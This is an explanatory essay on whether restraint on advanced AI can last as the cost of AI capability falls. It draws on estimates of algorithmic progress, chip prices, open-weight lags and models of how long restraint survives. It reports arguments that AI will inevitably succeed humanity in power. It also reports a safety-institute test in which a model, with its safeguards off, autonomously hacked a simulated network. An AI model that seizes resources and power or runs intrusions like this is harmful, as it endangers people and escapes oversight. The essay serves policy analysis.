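# Falling costs of AI capability and the long-run sustainability of restraint

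## What restraint means and why falling costs threaten it

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence, restraint means deliberately delaying or not building AI systems above some level of capability. Laws, international agreements, company policies and customs can all impose it. A restraint has to hold for everyone who could build such a system. The number of people who could do so depends largely on capability cost, the money needed to obtain an AI system with a fixed level of ability. That cost has been falling, so a limit that binds a few rich organisations now may later have to bind many people with ordinary computers.

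*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Work at the frontier takes thousands of such chips, so at first the treaty would restrict a handful of companies.

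But Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. A threshold of sixteen chips falls below one chip within three years. Even if chip prices never change, half a million dollars' worth of hardware shrinks in five years to about two thousand dollars' worth, the price of a good home computer. By then the rule has to cover millions of computer owners. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether monitoring them all would be possible and are certain that it would be undesirable. They propose restricting AI research as well, so that the methods stop improving.

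### Forms of restraint

People who call for restraint ask for different things. The most demanding proposal is a halt, which Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe. They think this might take decades. They would first build an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional infrastructure that would let the world impose a halt on demand.

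A cap allows progress up to a set level. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for a cap on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A cap can also rise in stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a version from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in which laboratories adopt common limits and do not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone.

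In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for a slower pace of AI development. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he writes. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

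Another form of restraint is refusing to build one kind of system while leaving the rest of the field alone. Scher and colleagues point to a petition against superintelligence that drew tens of thousands of signatures in late 2025, from well-known people and ordinary citizens as well as researchers. It called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty borrows from this approach by stopping general systems from advancing but exempting self-driving cars and other narrow applications.

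These forms of restraint overlap in practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a limit on the size of training runs slows development if it is mild and stops it if it is strict. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government needs largely the same apparatus to slow or steer AI as to halt it, because either way it must know who is training what, at home and in rival states. Falling costs therefore threaten every form of restraint, though not equally. If the computation required for a given capability falls threefold each year, a two-year slowdown has to withstand a ninefold drop, and a ten-year halt a drop of nearly sixty-thousandfold.

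### How capability gets cheaper

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP. Training uses large amounts of data to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the model, or inference, uses the finished weights to produce answers. Barnett gives a figure of 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) for training a frontier model, and a single cluster of only a few for running it afterwards. Most proposals rely on a compute threshold, a quantity of training compute above which a rule applies, because training is the stage that needs a conspicuous building full of chips.

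For somebody who trains a model from scratch, capability cost is roughly a product:

C = F × p

where F is the number of operations needed to reach the given ability and p is the price of one operation. Cheaper hardware lowers p. Better methods lower F, and improvement of this sort goes by the name of algorithmic progress. The two effects multiply, so if methods cut F to a third over some period while p halves, the cost falls to a sixth.

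The remaining route is to copy an existing model, which avoids most of this cost. Anyone who obtains the finished weights pays only to run them. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify these open-weight models. Other developers' weights may be stolen. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a portable drive. Imitation is a looser form of copying, in which a developer saves part of the original effort by training a new model on the outputs of an older one.

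A regulator would find chips easier to control than methods. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and Barnett considers new production fairly easy to track, though chips already scattered around the world would be hard to collect. He classes both continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even a developer who wanted to destroy a model could not prove they had done so, partly because ordinary training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many chips.

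Unlike the other routes, copying requires that somebody has already trained the forbidden system, since otherwise there is nothing to steal or imitate. Scher and colleagues rely on this when they argue for stopping before dangerous systems exist. Once such systems exist, controls would have to cover running them as well as training them, and so would have to extend to far smaller machines.

Better training methods have already allowed capable models to fall below one compute threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it backed California's AI safety bill, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended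 a threshold ten times lower. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms and warned that a rule based on 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as really bad news for most agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. The disclosure is good evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated within a few years, but not that private individuals can now do frontier training. A home graphics card doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 3,000 years to complete 10²⁵.

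### The argument from falling costs

The worry about long-run restraint comes down to a short argument, most of which people who disagree about nearly everything else share.

1. Capability cost keeps falling.
2. So the number of actors able to build a given system grows.
3. Among many able actors, some will want to proceed.
4. One is enough.
5. So restraint lasts only if every able actor is deterred, stopped or unwilling.

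*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if governments agree on a moratorium, algorithmic improvements will probably let actors build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. But the number of actors able to build it can grow more slowly than costs fall, because building it takes skill as well as money. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Skill may not limit the number of actors for long if AI systems take over the research, and Barnett expects that restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective.

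Premise 3 is a claim about probability. Suppose that each capable actor independently has a 1 per cent chance of proceeding. The chance that all n actors hold back is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95 per cent for five actors and less than 1 per cent for five hundred. To keep the overall risk steady as n grows, each actor's chance of proceeding must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that actors decide independently, but real actors watch one another. A credible threat or widespread revulsion could lower every actor's chance of proceeding at once, and a single known defector could raise it for everybody, since rivals would fear being left behind. So the arithmetic does not prove that somebody will proceed, but it does show how thorough the reluctance has to be once thousands of actors are able to proceed.

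"One is enough" is trivially true if it means only that a single builder breaks a restraint that was supposed to be universal. The argument needs the stronger claim that a single builder can do harm the rest of the world cannot contain. Scher and colleagues hold that this is true of superintelligence, wherever somebody builds it. With a less capable system, such as one that helps its user break into computer networks, the harm depends on how well the targets have protected themselves, and one reckless owner might do little damage.

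The conclusion is conditional. It sets out what lasting restraint would require but leaves open whether anyone can supply it, and the main views differ on this. Those who think restraint must fail accept all five statements and add that no arrangement can keep every able actor in check for ever. Those who look to surveillance and global governance also accept all five, but believe that a strong enough authority could deter or stop everyone. They follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely without such measures. People who value restraint as a way to gain time accept the argument for the long run but deny that it counts against a delay of years or decades. Advocates of defence reject premise 4 because they think a well-protected society could survive a few reckless builders. Those who trust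 in taboos, norms so internalised that most actors do not consider the forbidden act an option, reject premise 3 because ability can spread without the wish to use it.

None of the five depends on denying premise 1. That premise is still an empirical claim, and costs that have fallen for decades may stop falling.

### Succession and inevitability

The same argument supports a larger claim, that AI will inevitably succeed humanity as the most powerful kind of agent on earth. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concluded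 that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable.

Sutton does not appeal to falling costs in this argument, but his claim that researchers will not stop depends on them or something like them. If only a few companies under a few governments had the ability, they might well stop. It is hard to believe that everyone will stop only if the ability spreads so widely that someone continues, and if one is enough to defeat restraint. Without a unified authority, nobody could then stop them all. Sutton's conclusion does not follow if lasting restraint is possible. Even if it is impossible, he still has to show that the most intelligent systems will end up with the resources and the power, which premises 1 to 4 do not establish.

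Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes market incentives, rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. This argument is persuasive about the present, when the actors with the capability are mostly companies that need customers and investors. It is less persuasive about a future in which they also include governments seeking military advantage, or hobbyists with nothing to sell.

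Whether succession will happen is a separate question from whether it should. Sutton allows that succession could turn out well or badly. He encourages people to feel positive about it on other grounds, saying it would be a triumph of human self-understanding and a major transition in the history of the universe. Patel accepted all four steps of the prediction but was not reassured. He observed that future humans might turn out to be Nazis, and that no one would be content to hand them power just because they were human. Someone could also welcome succession but doubt that it will happen.

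Nobody can be obliged to prevent the inevitable, but the claim that restraint cannot last forever leaves open when the forbidden system arrives, who builds it and how carefully. Amodei makes a related point in his second essay, where he objects to picturing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends on how they go about it.

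## How fast AI capability has become cheaper

AI capability has no published price, so researchers estimate the two factors in C = F × p separately. They know fairly well how quickly p, the price of an operation, falls, because chips have prices and known speeds. They are much less sure about F, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. Estimates of how fast better methods reduce F range from about twofold to twentyfold a year. A restraint could exempt private individuals for a decade or so at the slowest of these rates, but would have to cover them within a few years at the fastest.

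### Measuring progress in training methods

The threefold figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's loss on standard collections of text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word. They started from a known relationship between loss and size:

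L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters in the model, D the amount of training text and E the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each word of text become more effective each year, as if N and D were growing, and estimated the growth rate from the data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so this growth can be converted directly into saved compute.

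They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a reduction of a little under threefold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes everything developers do to a model afterwards, including the training that teaches it to reason at length before answering, which has mattered a great deal since 2024.

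Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability more broadly. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed models and benchmarks on one scale, much as chess ratings do for players. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its own capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps a version of this scale up to date. Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute:

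capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with compute, F, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but use the same methods, and enough data was available for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To hold capability constant, ln F must therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year, so the compute required falls about sixfold.

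### Why the estimates differ

The sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. Estimating k from the LLaMA 2 family alone gives fourfold a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 family gives twentyfold. If more compute adds little capability, as the LLaMA 3.1 models suggest, then better methods must explain more of the observed improvement. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but found no strong reason to drop it. Their range, including statistical uncertainty, is 1 to 50. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

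Compute and methods improved in the same years and often in the same models, so a statistical fit cannot easily separate their effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the total progress measured in the 2024 paper by about a factor of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

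These figures do not describe a developer who only wants to catch up. Ho and colleagues excluded models that learned from other models' outputs, because the compute for the final training run understates what such models required. But a latecomer can train on other models' outputs, and can also use training recipes and data that did not exist when the first developer reached the same level. The cost of catching up could therefore fall faster than sixfold a year. For a developer starting from scratch, threefold a year looks like a cautious estimate and sixfold a reasonable central one. Estimates much above tenfold depend heavily on four LLaMA models.

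### Gains that depend on scale

Many methods save a different share of compute depending on the size of the training run, but the estimates so far treat a better method as a fixed multiplier that saves the same share at every size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each word, might make a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient.

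The 2024 estimate implies that models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain one innovation at a time. They trained small models, removed a single innovation from each, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Even with published estimates for the innovations they could not test, the total factor was still under 100.

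They found much of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a gap of 352 times. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text adds a factor of 3.7, and it also helps mainly in large runs. Including the improvements that help at every size, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

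At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same period may have been only twentyfold. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance roughly every two years, would have given a 32-fold gain in a decade.

The factor of 352 is extrapolated a long way, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and frontier models are thousands of times bigger. Better tuning of large LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The direction of the result is easier to trust because others have found it too. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small language models at two sizes. The methods they had classed as useful at any scale gave a combined saving of up to 3.5-fold, while those they had classed as dependent on compute made the smallest models worse.

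So people who train small models have gained much less from research than the frontier figures suggest. This is only partly reassuring, because regulators worry about people who want an ability that used to take an enormous training run, and scale-dependent methods reduce compute the most on those runs. But these reductions should shrink as the ability requires less compute. In Davidson's example, the new design cuts a run of 10²⁵ operations to a quarter of that size. If other methods later brought the same ability down to 10²⁰ operations, the next invention of this kind would cut the run by only about a tenth. The compute an ability requires should therefore fall more slowly as it approaches a hobbyist's budget than it did at the frontier, unless researchers keep finding methods that help at every size.

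### Chips and the price of running a model

Hardware improves more slowly and more predictably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Robi Rahman of Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of a fixed amount of performance drops by 30 per cent a year, which is equivalent to a 1.43-fold gain in performance per dollar. At 1.37-fold a year, about midway between the two estimates, the price of an operation halves every 2.2 years.

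Running a finished model has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what each model cost to run on three benchmarks. Among the models that offered the best score for the money at each date, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on hard science questions, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on software engineering. The software figure is based on only 13 data points, and its confidence interval includes a price increase.

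Prices include profit margins as well as costs, so the same team also looked at open-weight models alone. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. The price of reaching a given score with them fell about 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. After dividing by the improvement in chips, the team attributed roughly threefold a year to better methods. This matches the older estimate for pretraining, but it covers answering questions with a finished model, so neither figure confirms the other.

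Other researchers have reported declines of up to a thousandfold a year. Those figures are for the price per token (a word or fragment of a word), but modern reasoning models use far more tokens per question. The rate of decline also varied widely by performance level. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

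In the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because frontier models grew larger and reasoned for longer. Each year it costs less to match last year's ability but more to use the best model, so falling costs threaten a limit at a fixed level of ability much more directly than they threaten the lead of whoever spends the most.

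### What the developers disclosed in 2026

Until recently, these estimates relied on outsiders' guesses about the leading companies' compute use. Anthropic replaced some of this guesswork when it disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to backslashN, the company's figures include both pretraining and later stages of training, and many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations.

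This is good evidence about the direction of change but weak evidence about its speed, since Anthropic did not give a yearly rate. It also suggests that the older estimates may be too low. The sixfold figure depends on data about training compute, and if outsiders overestimate how much compute recent models used, they will attribute too little of the improvement to better methods.

Users of open-weight models skip the cost of training, so it matters how soon these models catch up with closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score to when its weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The leading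 American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagships were also roughly two to six months behind at release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar average of about four months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best existing systems is probably longer.

A lag of months is much shorter than the time training costs take to fall within private budgets. But the lag depends on decisions as well as costs. A well-funded developer trained Kimi K3.1 Pro and then chose to publish its weights. A law against releasing weights could lengthen the lag without making computation more expensive.

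Once a capable model exists, using it can cost very little. In the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In April 2026, a model had only just beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time.

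The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An ordinary customer could not buy the same attack for $168. The figure also leaves out the cost of training GPT-6.2 Astra.

### From $100 million to $10,000

Take an imaginary training run that costs $100 million today. A large company can afford it, and an individual could afford it at $10,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, so if methods improve a-fold a year and chips h-fold, the time required is

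t = ln(10,000) / ln(a × h)

With h at 1.37, the answer depends almost entirely on a:

| Yearly gain from methods | Where the figure comes from | Years to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only chips improve | 29 |
| 1.35-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' twentyfold gain at 10¹⁶ operations, spread over ten years | 15 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 6.5 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.4 |
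| 50-fold | Top of the 2025 range | 2.2 |

If methods improve threefold a year, they contribute a factor of nearly 1,300 over the six and a half years, while chips contribute less than 8. A training run that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 8 × 10²² at the end. That is still millions of times larger than the runs behind the 15-year figure, so that figure is closer to an outer limit than a forecast. Scale-dependence would probably slow the fall somewhat, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it would slow it as much as the 15-year figure implies.

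The 6.5-year figure assumes that progress in pretraining is representative of progress as a whole, and it would be too long if the later stages of training keep improving as they have since 2024. The 4.4-year figure depends on the uncertain value of k and on the assumption that methods save the same share of compute at every size. The 29-year figure assumes that research stops completely while the chip industry carries on as normal, and that no method already in use at a leading company ever leaks.

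All the rows leave out salaries, failed experiments and data collection, which can cost a newcomer more than the final run. They also assume that the newcomer knows the best methods, some of which companies keep secret, and that each trend continues at the same rate, although physical and economic limits may stop it before the price reaches $10,000. But the price could also fall faster than the rows show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI systems may take over much of the research and make methods improve faster than threefold.

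### How restraint would change the rates

Researchers measured all these rates while companies were spending as fast as they could. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Serious restraint would end that growth, and methods might then improve more slowly.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that steady growth in compute may explain much of what looks like steady invention. A limit on the size of training runs would prevent anyone from benefiting from methods that help only in very large runs. It would also make such methods harder to discover, since they can look useless or even harmful in small experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A restraint that cut demand for chips could also slow their improvement by reducing the revenue that pays for better designs.

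Sanderson and colleagues argue that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it, because some methods help at any scale. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company trained under American export controls in about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. The comparison is rough, since the two models differed in many ways and some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. DeepSeek also still had thousands of advanced chips, so its success is weak evidence of what researchers could do under a strict worldwide cap.

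Even a partial slowdown would matter. If restraint cut the yearly gain from methods from threefold to 1.5-fold and left chips alone, the imaginary $100 million run would take nearly 13 years to reach $10,000 instead of 6.5. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be. But a cap on compute would also give researchers a strong new reason to look for more efficient methods, because those would be the only legal way left to build a better model.

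## The view that restraint must fail in the end

Even if only chips kept improving, an individual could afford today's $100 million training run in about three decades. People who think restraint must fail conclude that no law or treaty can outlast such a trend. Most of them accept that governments could delay advanced AI but deny that anyone could prevent it for good.

### The technological completion conjecture

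Bostrom put the idea in its most general form in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his technological completion conjecture, he suggests that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

His reasoning resembles the argument from falling costs. Governments can withhold funding from a technology, but as long as science in general advances, better instruments and understanding will eventually make the technology "so easy that even a tiny effort will succeed". Researchers may also find an indirect route to the same ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, made a similar point as a joke in 2006. According to his "Moore's Law of Mad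 Science", the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Taken literally, this means that if destroying the world now requires an IQ of 160, it will require only 145 in 22 and a half years. The number of people who meet that minimum would rise from roughly a quarter of a million to about 11 million.

The condition concerns science as a whole, so it would still hold under a ban on AI research alone. Chip design, mathematics and neuroscience would keep improving. Scher and colleagues hope to keep their proposed research ban narrow, with negligible damage outside AI. A narrow ban would be easier to accept, but work in other fields could still advance AI indirectly.

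Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though science continues. Lasting restraint would be a case of the second kind, so anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that restraint must fail has assumed the point in dispute.

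He also distinguishes obtaining a capability from using it. A state can own nuclear weapons for decades without firing one. This distinction may matter less for superintelligence, because if its makers cannot control it, switching on a single system could cause the disaster. The conjecture also includes no dates. People were apparently flying paper lanterns on hot air before the year 200, but nobody went up in a balloon until 1783.

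### The argument from the history of invention

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the bolder claim that people who ban a technology "will only delay the inevitable". They compare humanity to a "roaring stream flowing into a valley". They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who writes with Scher.)

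The Mechanize founders' main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated civilisations also converge. The Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and the number zero. The founders infer that most problems have one efficient solution, which somebody finds soon after the prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

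But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. Their story shows that the world loses little time when one inventor drops out, so a company or country that holds back alone would delay a technology very little. It is much weaker evidence that a ban covering everyone able to build the technology would fail. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out whatever nobody invented. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never built carts, even though the Maya laid a paved road more than sixty miles long.

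Drago also objects that the essay's claim narrows as it goes on. At first, the claim is that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever it chooses. Later, it is that bans fail only when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". He calls the position unfalsifiable because its defenders can always say that an undeveloped technology was not decisive enough.

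This objection is fair against the broad claim, but the narrower claim is harder to dismiss. People can judge in advance which technologies would give their owners a quick and overwhelming advantage, and almost anyone would include advanced AI. The narrower claim also lets the founders explain two apparent counterexamples, since nuclear power has good substitutes and human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. But few technologies in history fit the narrower description, so only a handful of cases support the claim.

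Drago hopes to change the order in which technologies arrive, as governments did when they subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with coal. Success would matter a great deal for how safely AI arrives, but it would not prevent anyone from eventually building a given system.

### Those who welcome the outcome and those who fear it

Barnett and colleagues welcome the full automation they predict. They expect it to bring great wealth and cures that extend billions of lives, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about.

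Sutton is just as enthusiastic, though he expects slower progress. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" and suggested that creating them would take several decades. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) argues that people should avoid centralised control of AI "based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation. His case for inevitability begins from the fact that no organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, but he also told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve in the way one wants. So he predicts that nobody will have the authority to stop AI, and he also thinks nobody should. If enough people share the second view, it may help make the prediction come true, but it is not evidence that such an authority is impossible.

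Others, including Amodei, reach the same conclusion with dread. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for AI is so simple that AI was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. He described AI as a "glittering prize" that civilisation finds very hard to restrain. Later that year he argued for pacing frontier AI development, so he had become more hopeful about slowing AI down, though not about stopping it.

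In 2006 Yudkowsky thought it implausible that humanity would continue indefinitely without any mind exceeding the present upper limit on intelligence. He thought some strategies work if most people cooperate, but that giving up a technology usually requires everybody's cooperation. He compared the problem to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs must eventually turn up. He concluded then that somebody had to learn to build safe AI first, but he has since called for a worldwide halt.

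A prediction can be true even if the people who make it stand to profit. But it is somewhat stronger evidence when people who fear the outcome agree with the prediction than when people recruiting others to bring it about are confident in it. Amodei's testimony is mixed in this respect, since he fears the outcome and also runs a company that builds frontier AI.

### The weakest-link model

Yudkowsky's comparison involves repeated deals, but the earlier calculation, with its 1 per cent chance per actor, left out time. To add it, suppose that each of N able actors independently proceeds with probability p in any given year. The chance S that restraint survives for T years is then

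S = (1 − p)^(N × T)

because each of the N actors has to hold back in each of the T years. At a p of 0.1 per cent, an actor who would proceed about once in a thousand years, the results are:

| Able actors | Years | Chance that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 95% |
| 5 | 300 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

Five reliable actors can maintain a restraint for a decade but probably not for three centuries, and a thousand equally reliable actors cannot maintain it even for a decade. For a thousand actors to have a 90 per cent chance of maintaining it for 300 years, p would have to be about 3.5 in 10 million, roughly 2,800 times lower than the value assumed here.

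When p is small, N × p is approximately the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that restraint fails, given that it has lasted so far. With five actors, the rate is 0.5 per cent a year, so restraint lasts about 200 years on average. With a thousand actors, the average falls to about a year. As long as N and p stay fixed and p is above zero, S approaches zero over time, which is the mathematical basis for the view that restraint must fail.

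### Whether the hazard rate must stay constant

Real actors do not decide independently, and this can greatly change the chance that they all hold back. Suppose there is an even chance that a powerful norm takes hold everywhere and brings p to zero, and otherwise each actor's p is 0.2 per cent. The average p is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that a thousand actors all hold back for ten years is about 50 per cent instead of 0.005 per cent. For a given average p, anything that makes the actors hold back together or give way together improves the odds that nobody proceeds.

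The value of p is not fixed either, since better detection, harsher penalties or a bad accident could lower it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A government that expects to lose control of such a system has little to gain by building it first. The paper also cites the opposing argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a country stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Both arguments could be right, since a government's p depends on whether it thinks the winner of the race would control the system.

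N depends on who controls the necessary inputs. Amodei wants democracies to deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies, but he doubts this could work for more than a few years, because "on longer timescales, they will build their own chips". Scher and colleagues would limit N by restricting both hardware and research, and they warn that the longer governments wait, the more hardware there will be to track.

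Falling costs can raise the hazard rate even when the same few actors remain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival powers that pause AI development while both keep adding chips. If compute doubles every six months, a follower that secretly broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that broke it two years later would need less than six. As the time to respond shrinks, the two sides need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The direction of change is more informative. A pause becomes harder to keep if governments do nothing,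 but they can spend money and effort to counteract this.

If they keep pushing successfully, restraint need not fail at all. When the hazard rate h changes over time, the chance of surviving to time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

If the hazard rate is constant, its integral grows without limit and S falls to zero. But if the hazard starts at h₀ and declines continuously at a proportional rate k, the integral never exceeds h₀/k, and the chance that restraint lasts for ever is at least e^(−h₀/k). A hazard that starts at 1 per cent a year and declines by 5 per cent a year adds up to only 0.2 over all future time, which leaves an 82 per cent chance that restraint never fails. With a thousand actors and a p of 0.1 per cent, the combined hazard would have to halve every year to leave even a 24 per cent chance.

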